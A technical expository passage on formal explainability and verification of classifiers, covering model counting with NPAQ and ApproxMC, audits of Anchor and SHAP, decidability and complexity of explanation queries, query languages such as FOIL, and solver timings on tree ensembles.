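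One remedy is to use two-way constraints, so that the input determines every auxiliary variable. The other is projected counting, which counts each assignment to the input variables once if it extends to at least one solution. Projecting the shorter encoding onto x1, x2 and x3 gives the correct count of five.

Baluta and colleagues describe the same problem in the sorting circuits that translate vote counts into clauses. The condition x1 + x3 ≥ 2 holds for only one input, but their circuit has an output variable that can take either value, so the formula has two solutions. They therefore use projection and prove that the projected count is correct if every input with the property extends to a solution and every solution contains an input with the property.

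The second requirement matters because projection removes duplicate solutions but not wrong ones. The shorter encoding allows y = 0 for every input, so its projected count of rejected applicants is eight instead of three.

### How often do binarized networks break a rule?

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that encodes binarized networks as clauses and passes them to ApproxMC. They tested it on 84 networks with one to three hidden layers. Some networks classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted from 66 binary features whether a person earns over $50,000. NPAQ answered 1,025 of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each.

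For robustness, they took 30 test images and estimated how many altered versions of each image a network misclassifies. The table gives averages for two of the four architectures:

| Pixels flipped | Altered versions per image | One hidden layer, 76% accuracy | Three hidden layers, 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 2 | 5,051 | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 16.5% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 17.5% | 21.2% |
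| 5 | 75,287,520 | 22.3% | 38.7% |

The more accurate network was thus less robust in three of the four rows. The 38.7% average is uncertain because the tool ran out of time on 17 of the 30 images, so it covers only the other 13.

These robustness queries could have been answered without a model counter. At a million predictions per second, running a network on all 75 million versions of an image would take 75 seconds, whereas NPAQ exceeded 24 hours on 26 of the 480 queries.

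The income networks have up to 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, too many to enumerate. Changing only a person's gender altered the prediction for between 11% and 25% of the combinations of other features, depending on the network. One network predicted a high income only for the man in 9.1% of the combinations and only for the woman in 2.1%. Another predicted it only for the man in 5.8% and only for the woman in 10.2%. A random sample would also reveal violations this common, so the argument for counting depends on rarer ones.

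The fairness results also give an idea of how large the counter's errors actually are. For each network and attribute, the counter estimated in separate queries how often the prediction stays the same, rises or falls. The three shares should add up to 100%, and their actual totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%. The errors therefore seem to be much smaller than the guarantee allows.

The possible error in each count matters when comparing networks. Baluta and colleagues retrained the digit networks on deliberately altered images to try to make them more robust. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network misclassified more altered images than the original. But none of the averages changed by more than a factor of two, and the guarantee allows each count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so the comparison is convincing only if the actual errors were much smaller.

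Later work made these counts faster and easier to check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a version of ApproxMC that treats each neuron as a single constraint instead of translating it into clauses. It solved 868 of 960 robustness queries within a limit of 5,000 seconds each, compared with 770 for the ordinary ApproxMC and 424 for the exact counter Ganak.

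Their counter can also produce a certificate, which a separate, formally verified program checks. The certificate records the number of XOR constraints and the solutions that remain after adding them. During checking, a solver generates a proof that no other solutions remain, and a verified program checks this proof. Even with these checks, there is a small probability that the random constraints give a bad estimate. The new pipeline produced and checked certificates for 827 queries, compared with 41 for the clause-based pipeline, whose certificates must record the values of a huge number of auxiliary variables. *BDD4BNN* (2021) analyses binarized networks with decision diagrams instead of approximate counting.

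### Explanations with exceptions

An abductive explanation (AXp) requires every input with the chosen feature values to have the predicted class, while a probabilistic explanation requires only a large enough share of those inputs to have it. Counting can measure this share.

For the rejected applicant (1,0,0), with a steady job, debts and no guarantor, the shares are:

| Features fixed | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
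|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rejected | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The only AXp is {2,3}. If the prediction only has to hold for 70% of the inputs that match the explanation, {3} is a shorter explanation, because the model rejects three of the four possible applicants without a guarantor.

Probabilistic explanations are harder to find because adding a feature can lower the share. The model rejects 3/8 of all inputs but only 1/4 of those with x1 = 1, because a steady job counts in an applicant's favour. Adding feature 1 to {3} lowers the share from 3/4 to 1/2.

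The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening. Suppose it requires a share of 70% and tries to drop feature 2 first. That leaves {1,3}, with a share of 1/2, so the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then keeps feature 3, because {1,2} also has a share of 1/2, and drops feature 1. The result is {2,3}, although feature 3 alone is enough.

A second pass would correct this result, but repeated passes don't always help. Consider a classifier of two objects, each red, green or blue, that gives class 1 if both are red or neither is. Suppose both are red and we require a share of 50%. Fixing only one object as red gives a share of 1/3, so the algorithm cannot drop either feature. Yet with neither fixed, five of the nine colour combinations have class 1, which meets the requirement. To be sure of finding a minimal set, an algorithm may have to test many sets of features, and each test requires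 a count instead of a search for one counterexample.

### How precise are Anchor's rules?

The heuristic tool Anchor returns a rule, such as "white and male", and an estimate of the rule's precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. A tool that counts the inputs satisfying a formula can check this estimate if the classifier is encoded in logic.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) used model counting to measure the precision of the rules that Anchor generates to explain a classifier's predictions. They tested binarized networks with three hidden blocks and about 25 neurons per layer. Their formula combines the network, the rule and a description of the valid inputs. The rule's precision is the number of solutions with the predicted class divided by the number of all solutions. They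 ran Anchor on 300 test inputs from each of three datasets and used ApproxMC for the counts. Anchor's own precision estimates averaged more than 0.99.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Mean gap, all inputs | Mean gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (loan approval) | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult (income) | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The gap is the difference between Anchor's estimate of a rule's precision and the precision found by counting. The gaps are smaller, but do not disappear, among nearby inputs, which match the rule and differ from the original input in at most half the remaining features. Smaller gaps are expected there because Anchor explains predictions locally.

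Part of the gap may not be an error by Anchor. The tool draws its samples from the training data, while the count gives equal weight to every combination of values, including very unlikely ones. A rule can therefore be 99% precise for the people in the data and much less precise for all conceivable people. The audit does show that Anchor's precision figure can't be assumed to hold for all inputs.

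The precision is also a ratio of two approximate counts, each with a tolerance of 0.8, so the guarantee alone would permit errors larger than these gaps. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the observed error was 0.037. They acknowledge that random sampling would have been efficient for the unrestricted case, but they chose a counter because it can also handle complicated conditions on the inputs.

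Anchor's predecessor, LIME, gives each feature a score but no estimate of precision, so this audit could not cover it.

### The dispute over Shapley scores

The SHAP tool also scores features, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players join one at a time, and each player's value is the average change in the payoff when they join, over all possible orders. In SHAP, the players are features, and the payoff of a set of features is the model's average output when those features have the instance's values and the others vary.

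For the rejected applicant (1,0,0), the average output starts at 5/8 and ends at 0. The exact scores are 0.083 for the job, −0.292 for the debt and −0.417 for the missing guarantor. The job is irrelevant to this rejection, in the sense that no AXp contains it, but its score is not zero.

An irrelevant feature can even have the highest score. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four 0/1 features. The classifier gives class 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. For the input (0,0,0,0), the class is 0 and the only AXp is {2,3,4}, because these three zeros settle the class whatever x1 is. Changing any one of them changes the class. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, yet its score has the largest absolute value:

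| Feature | Relevant? | SHAP's game | Logic-based game |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | no | 0.172 | 0 |
| x2, x3, x4 | yes | −0.120 each | 1/3 each |

This is because fixing x1 = 0 doubles the share of inputs with class 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. This change in the average counts toward x1's SHAP score, even though the actual input has class 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four 0/1 features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by Shapley value for at least one input. This happens in 10% of the roughly one million pairs of function and input, and an irrelevant feature ranks first in 0.16%. The figures cover every possible non-constant function, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this problem exist for any number of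 variables.

Whether these scores are wrong depends on what "important" means. They correctly describe how each feature shifts the average output. But proponents of Shapley scores also promised that a feature without influence on a prediction would get zero, and critics argue that users will assume this when they read the scores. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote a defence of SHAP based on its wide use and its contributions to scientific discoveries, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour.

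Marques-Silva attributes the problem to the game that SHAP uses, and the critics do not reject Shapley values altogether. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) considers several replacement games. Just changing the output to "same class" or "different class" and averaging again does not help, because the result is still a Boolean classifier with the same problem.

The proposed logic-based game instead gives a set of features a payoff of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is the share of all orders of adding the features in which adding that one makes the set guarantee the prediction. For the applicant (1,0,0), debt and guarantor get 1/2 each and job gets 0. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), guarantor gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. Economists have used the same kind of game since the 1950s to measure the power of voters.

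In this game, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores need no assumption about how likely each input is, and they work for classes that are not numbers. However, they no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and a set of features that fixes the class for all but one input in a million counts the same as a set that does not constrain the class at all.

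A polynomial-time algorithm computes exact scores for SHAP's game on d-DNNF circuits, and therefore on SDDs and OBDDs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) used it to compare exact scores with the output of the SHAP tool, which only approximates them. Marques-Silva and Huang report little or no correlation between the two. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the logic-based scores. The nuSHAP tool approximates them by sampling.

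Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. They used a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top few features. The average was 0.84 for the iris data, about 0.7 for another small dataset, and below 0.55 for the other nine, including 0 for the digits. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the first two datasets.

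The comparison doesn't directly show that SHAP is wrong, because the two tools measure different things. nuSHAP tested sufficiency on a sample of inputs, not on a formula for the model, so a set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features has a different class. This can happen simply because few sampled inputs match.

### When inputs are not equally likely

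Most of these counts treat all inputs as equally likely, which is the main objection to them. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) state this assumption for their analysis of SHAP scores in *The Explanation Game*. A statement such as "75% of applicants without a guarantor are rejected" depends on the assumption, but an AXp does not, because a guarantee for every input holds however common each input is.

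Baluta and colleagues tested trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen class whenever an image contains a certain pattern. One attack succeeded on 77.7% of the test images with the pattern, but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. They interpret such differences as evidence that the attack fails to generalize. But almost all possible images are meaningless noise, so an attacker would care more about the success rate on test images.

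Weighted counting, which also computes probabilities in Bayesian networks, can weight each input by its probability. Suppose the three features are independent, 80% of applicants have a steady job and 70% have little debt. Among applicants without a guarantor, the model approves only those with both, or 0.8 · 0.7 = 56%. It rejects the other 44%, not the 75% found by counting all inputs equally, so "no guarantor" is no longer a good explanation of a rejection.

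Probabilities for single features are not enough if the features are related. With the same 80% and 70%, the share of applicants who have both a steady job and little debt could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the model could reject between 30% and 50% of those without a guarantor. A Bayesian network can describe such relationships, and its weighted formula can be joined to the classifier's clauses. The reliability of the answer then depends on the network's probabilities.

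Counting the inputs to a tree ensemble requires weights even if every measurement is equally likely. In the boosted Iris model, petal lengths from 4.75 to 4.85 form one interval and all lengths under 2.45 form another. An unweighted count of interval combinations treats the two intervals equally, although the second is more than twenty times as wide.

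## Which of these questions are decidable, and how hard are they?

A question about a family of models is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the correct answer for every model in the family. It is tractable if some algorithm also finishes quickly, which usually means in time polynomial in the size of the model. A question can be decidable without being tractable. For example, running a classifier with 60 binary features on every input would answer any question about its behaviour, but would take far too long.

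If a question is undecidable, no algorithm answers it correctly for every model in the family, but someone may still prove the answer for a particular one.

### Real-valued inputs

Every question about a classifier with finitely many inputs is decidable. With real-valued features, decidability depends on the arithmetic that the classifier performs.

| Classifier | What an exact formula needs | Decidable? |
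|---|---|---|
| any classifier with finitely many inputs | 0/1 variables | yes |
| tree ensembles and ReLU networks | linear constraints | yes |
| classifiers that multiply features | polynomials | yes |
| networks with sigmoids | exponentials | unknown |

Once we choose whether each hidden neuron of a ReLU network is active or inactive, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming either finds a solution or proves that none exists. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N combinations of these choices, so an algorithm can try them all.

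Some classifiers also multiply features, for example to compute a body mass index. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and logical symbols. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers of unlimited size.

A sigmoid maps a sum t to e^t/(e^t + 1), so an exact formula needs the exponential function. Tarski also asked whether the arithmetic of real numbers stays decidable when this function is added, and the question has been open since the 1950s. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that this extended arithmetic is decidable exactly when an algorithm can verify all networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (another S-shaped function) and the logarithmic activation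 ln(ReLU(t) + 1).

One direction is simple, because exponential arithmetic can describe all four activations. The other is more surprising, because a network multiplies its inputs only by constants. Constraints on such networks can still express products by using logarithms, since for numbers of at least 1, w = u · v holds exactly when ln w = ln u + ln v. The theorem covers the four activations together, so networks with sigmoids alone could be decidable even if exponential arithmetic is not.

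Exact ties between class scores are the hard case. If two scores differ, computing enough digits will show it, but no number of digits can prove that they are equal. Schanuel's conjecture would remove this obstacle, because the conjecture is, roughly, that exponentials produce no unexpected equalities. *Joint distribution of leftmost digits in positional notation and Schanuels's conjecture* (2026) states it precisely. Take m complex numbers whose only linear combination with rational coefficients that equals zero is the one with all coefficients zero. Then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least m satisfy no common nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. For the single number 1, this is the known fact that e solves no such equation.

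Macintyre and Wilkie proved that exponential arithmetic is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, prove the same result differently. Assuming the conjecture, they give a set of axioms that proves or refutes every statement of this arithmetic, so an algorithm can go through all possible proofs until it finds one for the statement or its negation. The conjecture remains unproved, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) still assumes it.

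Allowing a small error makes the question decidable without assuming any conjecture. *Verisig* (2018), a method for checking control systems that contain sigmoid networks, relies on this. Suppose a network is safe if its output stays below 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1. With a tolerance ε, the algorithm only has to decide whether the highest output is at least −ε, a problem that Isac and colleagues describe as NP-complete. If it isn't, the network is safe. If it is, the network may be unsafe or just close to the limit, and we can repeat the check with a smaller ε, though this never gives a definite answer if the highest output is exactly 0.

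### Inputs of unlimited length

Classifiers of text or event logs take sequences of any length, so they have infinitely many possible inputs even if each symbol comes from a short list. One such classifier is a transformer encoder, which reads a whole sequence and uses "attention" to combine information from different positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a given encoder accepts at least one sequence. They chose this question because many others involve it. For example, a set of keywords is enough to mark a message as spam exactly when the filter accepts no message containing all of them.

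Whether an encoder accepts any sequence at all is undecidable if it calculates with exact numbers and its attention selects only the positions with the highest score. The proof starts from an undecidable puzzle about fitting square tiles together. A sequence lists the tiles of a pattern, and the encoder uses attention to check that neighbouring tiles match, so it accepts some sequence exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The question stays undecidable even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. It is also undecidable for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, because they can simulate any computer program.

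These results rule out a method that is automatic, always correct and always finishes. They do not rule out methods that sometimes give up.

The question becomes decidable if we either limit the length of the sequence or use a fixed number of bits for every calculation, as real hardware does. With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if we measure running time against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if we measure it against the number of digits needed to write the limit. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time. Fixing the number of bits has a similar effect to limiting the length, but the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

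Some questions remain decidable even when inputs can be of any length. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) treats a rule about events over time as a classifier of event logs. Deciding whether any log satisfies a given rule is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. If the log's length is limited, the problem is NP-complete. An AXp of a rejected log consists of events that make the violation unavoidable. In one example, a delivery robot must charge immediately after its battery is low. If the battery is low at the last step, that fact alone is an AXp, because no step remains for charging.

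### Five classes of difficulty

For finite inputs, complexity theory compares how hard the questions are. Five classes cover most queries about classifiers:

| Class | Example query | Why the query belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Can changing at most k features change the class? | one run of the classifier confirms a "yes" |
| coNP | Do these feature values guarantee the class? | one counterexample confirms a "no" |
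| D^P | Is this set of features an AXp? | it combines one coNP question with one NP question |
| Σ₂ᵖ | Do some k features guarantee the class? | it asks whether there is a set that works for all inputs |
| #P | How many inputs with these values get class 1? | it counts the solutions of an NP question |

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Barceló, Monet and colleagues proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that the NP, coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P queries in the table are complete for their classes for ReLU networks with 0/1 inputs.

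Finding an AXp is easier than finding a smallest one. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, note that a polynomial number of SAT calls is enough to find one AXp, as in the deletion algorithm. Finding a smallest AXp requires searching over sets of features and checking each candidate set over all inputs.

Relevancy, whether a feature belongs to at least one AXp, is also in Σ₂ᵖ. A feature is relevant exactly when some sufficient set contains it and stops being sufficient without it. If we shrink such a set to an AXp, the feature has to stay, because the set's other features are not sufficient. A proof of relevancy therefore needs only the set, a check that it is sufficient, and one counterexample showing that it is not sufficient without the feature.

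Counting is at least as hard as any of these yes/no questions. Toda proved that a fast algorithm for #P would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy starts with NP and coNP, continues with Σ₂ᵖ, and adds another alternation of "there is" and "for all" at each level.

All these classes matter only if they are harder than polynomial time, which nobody has proved. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) still described P versus NP as open. A proof from November 2026 settled a related algebraic question by showing that polynomially many additions and multiplications are not enough to compute the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries, as a polynomial. Computing the permanent is #P-complete even for matrices of zeros and ones, but the proof does not rule out a polynomial-time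 algorithm, because an ordinary program can also inspect individual bits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that it remains unknown whether #P problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

Constraints between features can make explanations harder to find. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier gives class 1 to anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "pregnant" and "woman" are both AXps, but "pregnant" is redundant because "woman" covers everyone it covers and more. There can be a very large number of redundant AXps. Suppose the class equals the 21st of 21 features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are 1. If all features are 1, any ten of the first 20 form an AXp, which gives 184,756 explanations in addition to the 21st feature alone. Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep only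 explanations that no other sufficient set strictly covers. Finding these is much harder, because each candidate has to be compared with all other sufficient sets. They reduce the computation by checking only a sample of inputs, but the explanations may then conflict with each other.

### Why checking an AXp of a forest is D^P-complete

Izza and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given set of features is an AXp of a majority-vote forest is D^P-complete. The problem is in D^P because an AXp must meet two conditions. The set must be sufficient, which is a coNP question, and removing any one feature must make it insufficient, which is an NP question because one counterexample per feature proves it.

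To show that the problem is also D^P-hard, they translate a known D^P-complete problem into it. The known problem is to decide whether a given conjunction is a prime implicant of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of variables or their negations.

For a DNF with n terms, the forest has

- one tree per term, which votes 1 if the input satisfies the term and 0 otherwise;
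- n − 1 trees without any tests, which always vote 1.

There are 2n − 1 trees, an odd number, so ties cannot occur and a majority needs n votes. The n − 1 constant trees all vote for class 1, so class 1 wins exactly when at least one term's tree also votes for it, which is when the formula is true.

The loan classifier, (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, has two terms, so its forest has three trees:

| Input | Tree for x1 ∧ x2 | Tree for x3 | Constant tree | Class |
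|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tree for a term tests its variables in turn and votes 0 as soon as one has the wrong value, so it is no larger than the term and the translation is fast. A set of feature values guarantees class 1 in the forest exactly when it makes the formula true, so the AXps of an input in class 1 correspond to the prime implicants that the input satisfies. To test whether x1 ∧ x2 is a prime implicant, we pick an input with x1 = x2 = 1, such as (1,1,0), and ask whether {1,2} is an AXp for that input.

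The result extends to weighted forests and boosted trees, because a majority-vote forest can be translated into either with little increase in size. Checking a CXp is also D^P-complete, but with the two parts reversed. Checking that the set can change the class is now the NP part, and checking that no smaller set can do so is the coNP part.

Izza and colleagues conclude that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one AXp of a forest is unlikely. If the DNF encoded by the forest is always true, the empty set is the only AXp of any input. An algorithm that found one AXp in polynomial time could therefore tell whether a DNF is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. This argument is needed because some AXp might be easy to find even if checking an arbitrary set is hard.

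Limiting the depth of the trees does not help much. Deciding whether a DNF is always true is coNP-complete even if every term has only three variables, and the tree for each such term has a depth of three.

### Which models are easy for which queries

The table covers classifiers with 0/1 features and two classes. "Fast" means polynomial time, and "SAT calls" means a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. The entries for smallest AXps show how hard it is to decide whether an AXp with at most k features exists.

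| Model | One AXp | Smallest AXp | One CXp | Relevancy | Counting | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | fast | NP-complete | fast | fast | fast | Barceló and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, linear | fast | fast | fast | NP-complete | #P-complete | Izza and colleagues, Barceló and colleagues |
| Monotone | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete | #P-complete | arguments below |
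| d-DNNF circuits | fast | NP-complete | fast | in NP | fast | Huang and colleagues |
| Majority-vote forests | SAT calls | in Σ₂ᵖ | SAT calls | in Σ₂ᵖ | #P-complete | Izza and colleagues |
| ReLU networks | SAT calls | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | SAT calls | in Σ₂ᵖ | #P-complete | Barceló and colleagues |

Most queries are easy to answer for decision trees because every CXp comes from a leaf. For each leaf with a different class, we list the features that must change for the input to reach it. The CXps are the lists that contain no other list. In a tree for the loan classifier, the rejected applicant (1,0,0) gets the lists {2}, {3} and {1,3}, so the CXps are {2} and {3}. A feature is relevant if it appears in a CXp. But a smallest AXp is a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every CXp, and finding such a set is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-complete.

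A linear classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold. To guarantee that the sum stays high enough, we fix the features whose change would lower it most. The pregnancy classifier outputs "yes" when 3.12u + 2.71b + 6.79s ≥ 4.69, where u, b and s stand for positive urine, blood and scan results. If all three tests are positive, the scan contributes the most, and its 6.79 is enough by itself. The scan is therefore a smallest AXp, which we found just by sorting the weights.

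Relevancy is harder for linear classifiers. Suppose four features have weights 4, 6, 9 and 1, the threshold is 14, and all features are 1. The feature with weight 1 is relevant only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 13, so that adding 1 reaches the threshold. It is relevant because 4 + 9 = 13. With a threshold of 12, the other weights would have to add up to 11, which is impossible, so the feature is irrelevant. Deciding whether some of a set of numbers add up to a given total is NP-complete. Both relevancy and counting can be computed quickly if the weights are small whole numbers, because only a limited number of sums are possible.

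For a monotone classifier, running the model once replaces a solver call. To test whether some values guarantee approval, we set all other features to their worst value and run the model. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), the model still approves (0,1,1) and (0,0,1) but rejects (0,0,0), so three runs yield the AXp {3}. Relevancy and counting are at least as hard in this row as for linear classifiers with positive weights, which are monotone. Finding a smallest AXp is also hard because it can again require finding a smallest hitting set, for example if an applicant must meet at least one condition from each of several lists.

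Huang and colleagues' polynomial-time method for d-DNNFs also finds one CXp. It works for any type of circuit in which we can fix some features and then quickly check whether any input gets class 1 and whether all inputs do. Finding a smallest AXp is at least as hard for d-DNNFs as for decision trees, because a tree converts easily into a d-DNNF with one "and" per path to class 1. For forests, counting the inputs of class 1 is #P-complete, because the construction in the D^P proof turns the solutions of any DNF into those inputs, and counting a DNF's solutions is #P-complete.

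Barceló and colleagues propose measuring the interpretability of a class of models by how hard such questions are to answer for it, though they do not claim that this captures how well people understand a model. By this measure, trees and linear models are both more interpretable than ReLU networks for finding smallest AXps. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall, because finding smallest AXps is easier for linear models and counting is easier for trees.

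### Languages for asking questions

A user could write queries in a common language, as people do with databases, instead of needing a separate algorithm for each query. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) proposes one called FOIL (first-order interpretability logic). Its variables stand for partial inputs, in which some features may have the value ⊥, for "unknown". The loan classifier has 27 partial inputs. FOIL has two basic statements besides equality. Pos(x) means x has no unknown values and gets class 1, and x ⊆ y means y agrees with x wherever x has a known value.

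| Question | FOIL formula |
|---|---|
| Is x complete? | Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → x = y) |
| Does the model approve anyone without a steady job? | ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ (0,⊥,⊥) ⊆ x) |
| Does a guarantor guarantee approval? | ∀x (((⊥,⊥,1) ⊆ x ∧ Full(x)) → Pos(x)) |

FOIL can also express AXps and individual fairness. But Arenas and colleagues prove that even a short query can be NP-hard for decision trees and OBDDs. An example is whether a partial input can be completed to an input of class 1 that stays in class 1 when any one feature is changed. For the loan classifier and the partial input (1,⊥,⊥), the answer is yes, because (1,1,1) is such an input. Queries that use only "there is" or only "for all" take polynomial time on both types of model. Every fixed FOIL query takes polynomial time on OBDDs that test every feature on every path and have a bounded number of nodes per feature.

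Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, found two further problems. FOIL cannot express "this is a smallest sufficient reason", because it cannot compare the sizes of two sets of features. And for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, some FOIL query on decision trees is hard for that level, so a polynomial number of SAT calls is unlikely to be enough. They therefore add size comparisons and restrict "for all" and "there is" in three versions for trees:

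| Language | What it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DT-FOIL | restricted uses of "for all" and "there is" | polynomial time |
| Q-DT-FOIL | also unrestricted uses, but without alternating between the two | a constant number of SAT calls |
| OPT-DT-FOIL | a search for the best answer by a criterion the user chooses | a polynomial number of SAT calls |

OPT-DT-FOIL can express queries for a smallest AXp, for example, or for the largest set of features that can vary without changing the class. None of these languages can express counting over inputs, so they cannot express SHAP scores.

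Liu and Lorini instead use a modal logic, in which a formula describes one input and its operators refer to other inputs. The formula [X]φ holds for an input if φ holds for every input with the same values for the features in X. For example, if X is {2,3} and φ is "rejected", the formula holds for the applicant (1,0,0), so the applicant's values for features 2 and 3 are sufficient for the rejection.

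### What hardness means for a small model

A hardness result describes how worst-case running time grows across a family of models, but it is little help in predicting the time for any single model. The trees in the three-tree Iris forest have 4, 3 and 3 leaves, so a program can answer any entailment check by going through all 36 combinations of leaves. With the number of trees fixed, this method takes polynomial time however many features there are. But 100 trees with 16 leaves each have about 10^120 combinations. For ReLU networks, 20 hidden neurons already require about a million linear programs. Only very small models are therefore sure to avoid impractical worst-case running times.

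The models in hardness proofs can also be unlike trained ones. In the D^P proof, for example, almost half the trees in the forest ignore the input. A solver may exploit regularities in trained models that these constructions lack. Lance Fortnow points out more generally in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP is compatible with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about, and that a proof of P = NP might yield only an algorithm too slow to use.

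These hardness results mean that, unless P = NP, no solver can run in polynomial time on every forest or ReLU network. A solver may therefore succeed on a hundred models and still time out on the next one of the same size.

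## How large a classifier can be handled in practice?

The only way to find out how large a trained model solvers can handle is to test them. The timings below were measured on different machines, in different years and for different questions, so a two- or threefold difference between studies means little.

### Tree ensembles

The developers of the SAT and MaxSAT encodings for tree ensembles tested them on 31 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes. They used a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 GB of memory and allowed 300 seconds per explanation. Each majority-vote forest had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 3 to 6. The table gives average results for six datasets:

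| Dataset | Features | Classes | Variables | Clauses | Features in an AXp | Time per AXp (s) | Time per CXp (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 17,854 | 29,230 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 29,530 | 66,776 | 6.0 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 9,938 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 34,293 | 64,187 | 23.2 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 44,523 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
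| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 36,708 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 | 0.87 |

On 29 of the 31 datasets, computing an AXp took less than a second on average. The four datasets with ten or more classes were the slowest, probably because the solver has more classes to rule out. The number of features mattered less, since sonar has 60 and was among the faster datasets. Formula size also doesn't predict the time well. The magic and texture formulas have about the same number of clauses, but texture took more than six times as long.

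Verification was about as fast. Robustness checks on the same forests took between 0.05 and 2.7 seconds on average, and the four individual fairness checks took between 0.05 and 0.42 seconds, including the time to build the formula.

For boosted trees with 50 trees per class, the MaxSAT method explained every instance, taking 3.2 seconds on average and 42 seconds at most. The SMT method averaged 16.7 seconds and took almost 25 minutes in its slowest case. The two methods' times were closer for CXps, and the SMT method was sometimes faster on small datasets with two classes.

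Some of the MaxSAT method's speed comes from reusing work. The deletion algorithm makes many similar queries in a row, and a solver that retains information from earlier ones ran 2.6 times faster on average. It also helps to start with the rival class that most recently produced a counterexample, which reduced the average time for CXps on the waveform-40 dataset from 24.4 to 3.5 seconds.

Finding a smallest CXp takes three to five times as long as finding an ordinary one, with a limit of 600 seconds instead of 300:

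| Ensemble | Ordinary CXp: features | Time (s) | Smallest CXp: features | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote forests | 3.0 | 0.31 | 1.79 | 1.55 |
| Weighted forests | 3.31 | 3.51 | 1.66 | 18.10 |
| Boosted trees | 1.88 | 1.30 | 1.52 | 4.30 |

For boosted trees the extra time is often wasted, because the ordinary CXp already had the smallest possible size in 83% of cases.

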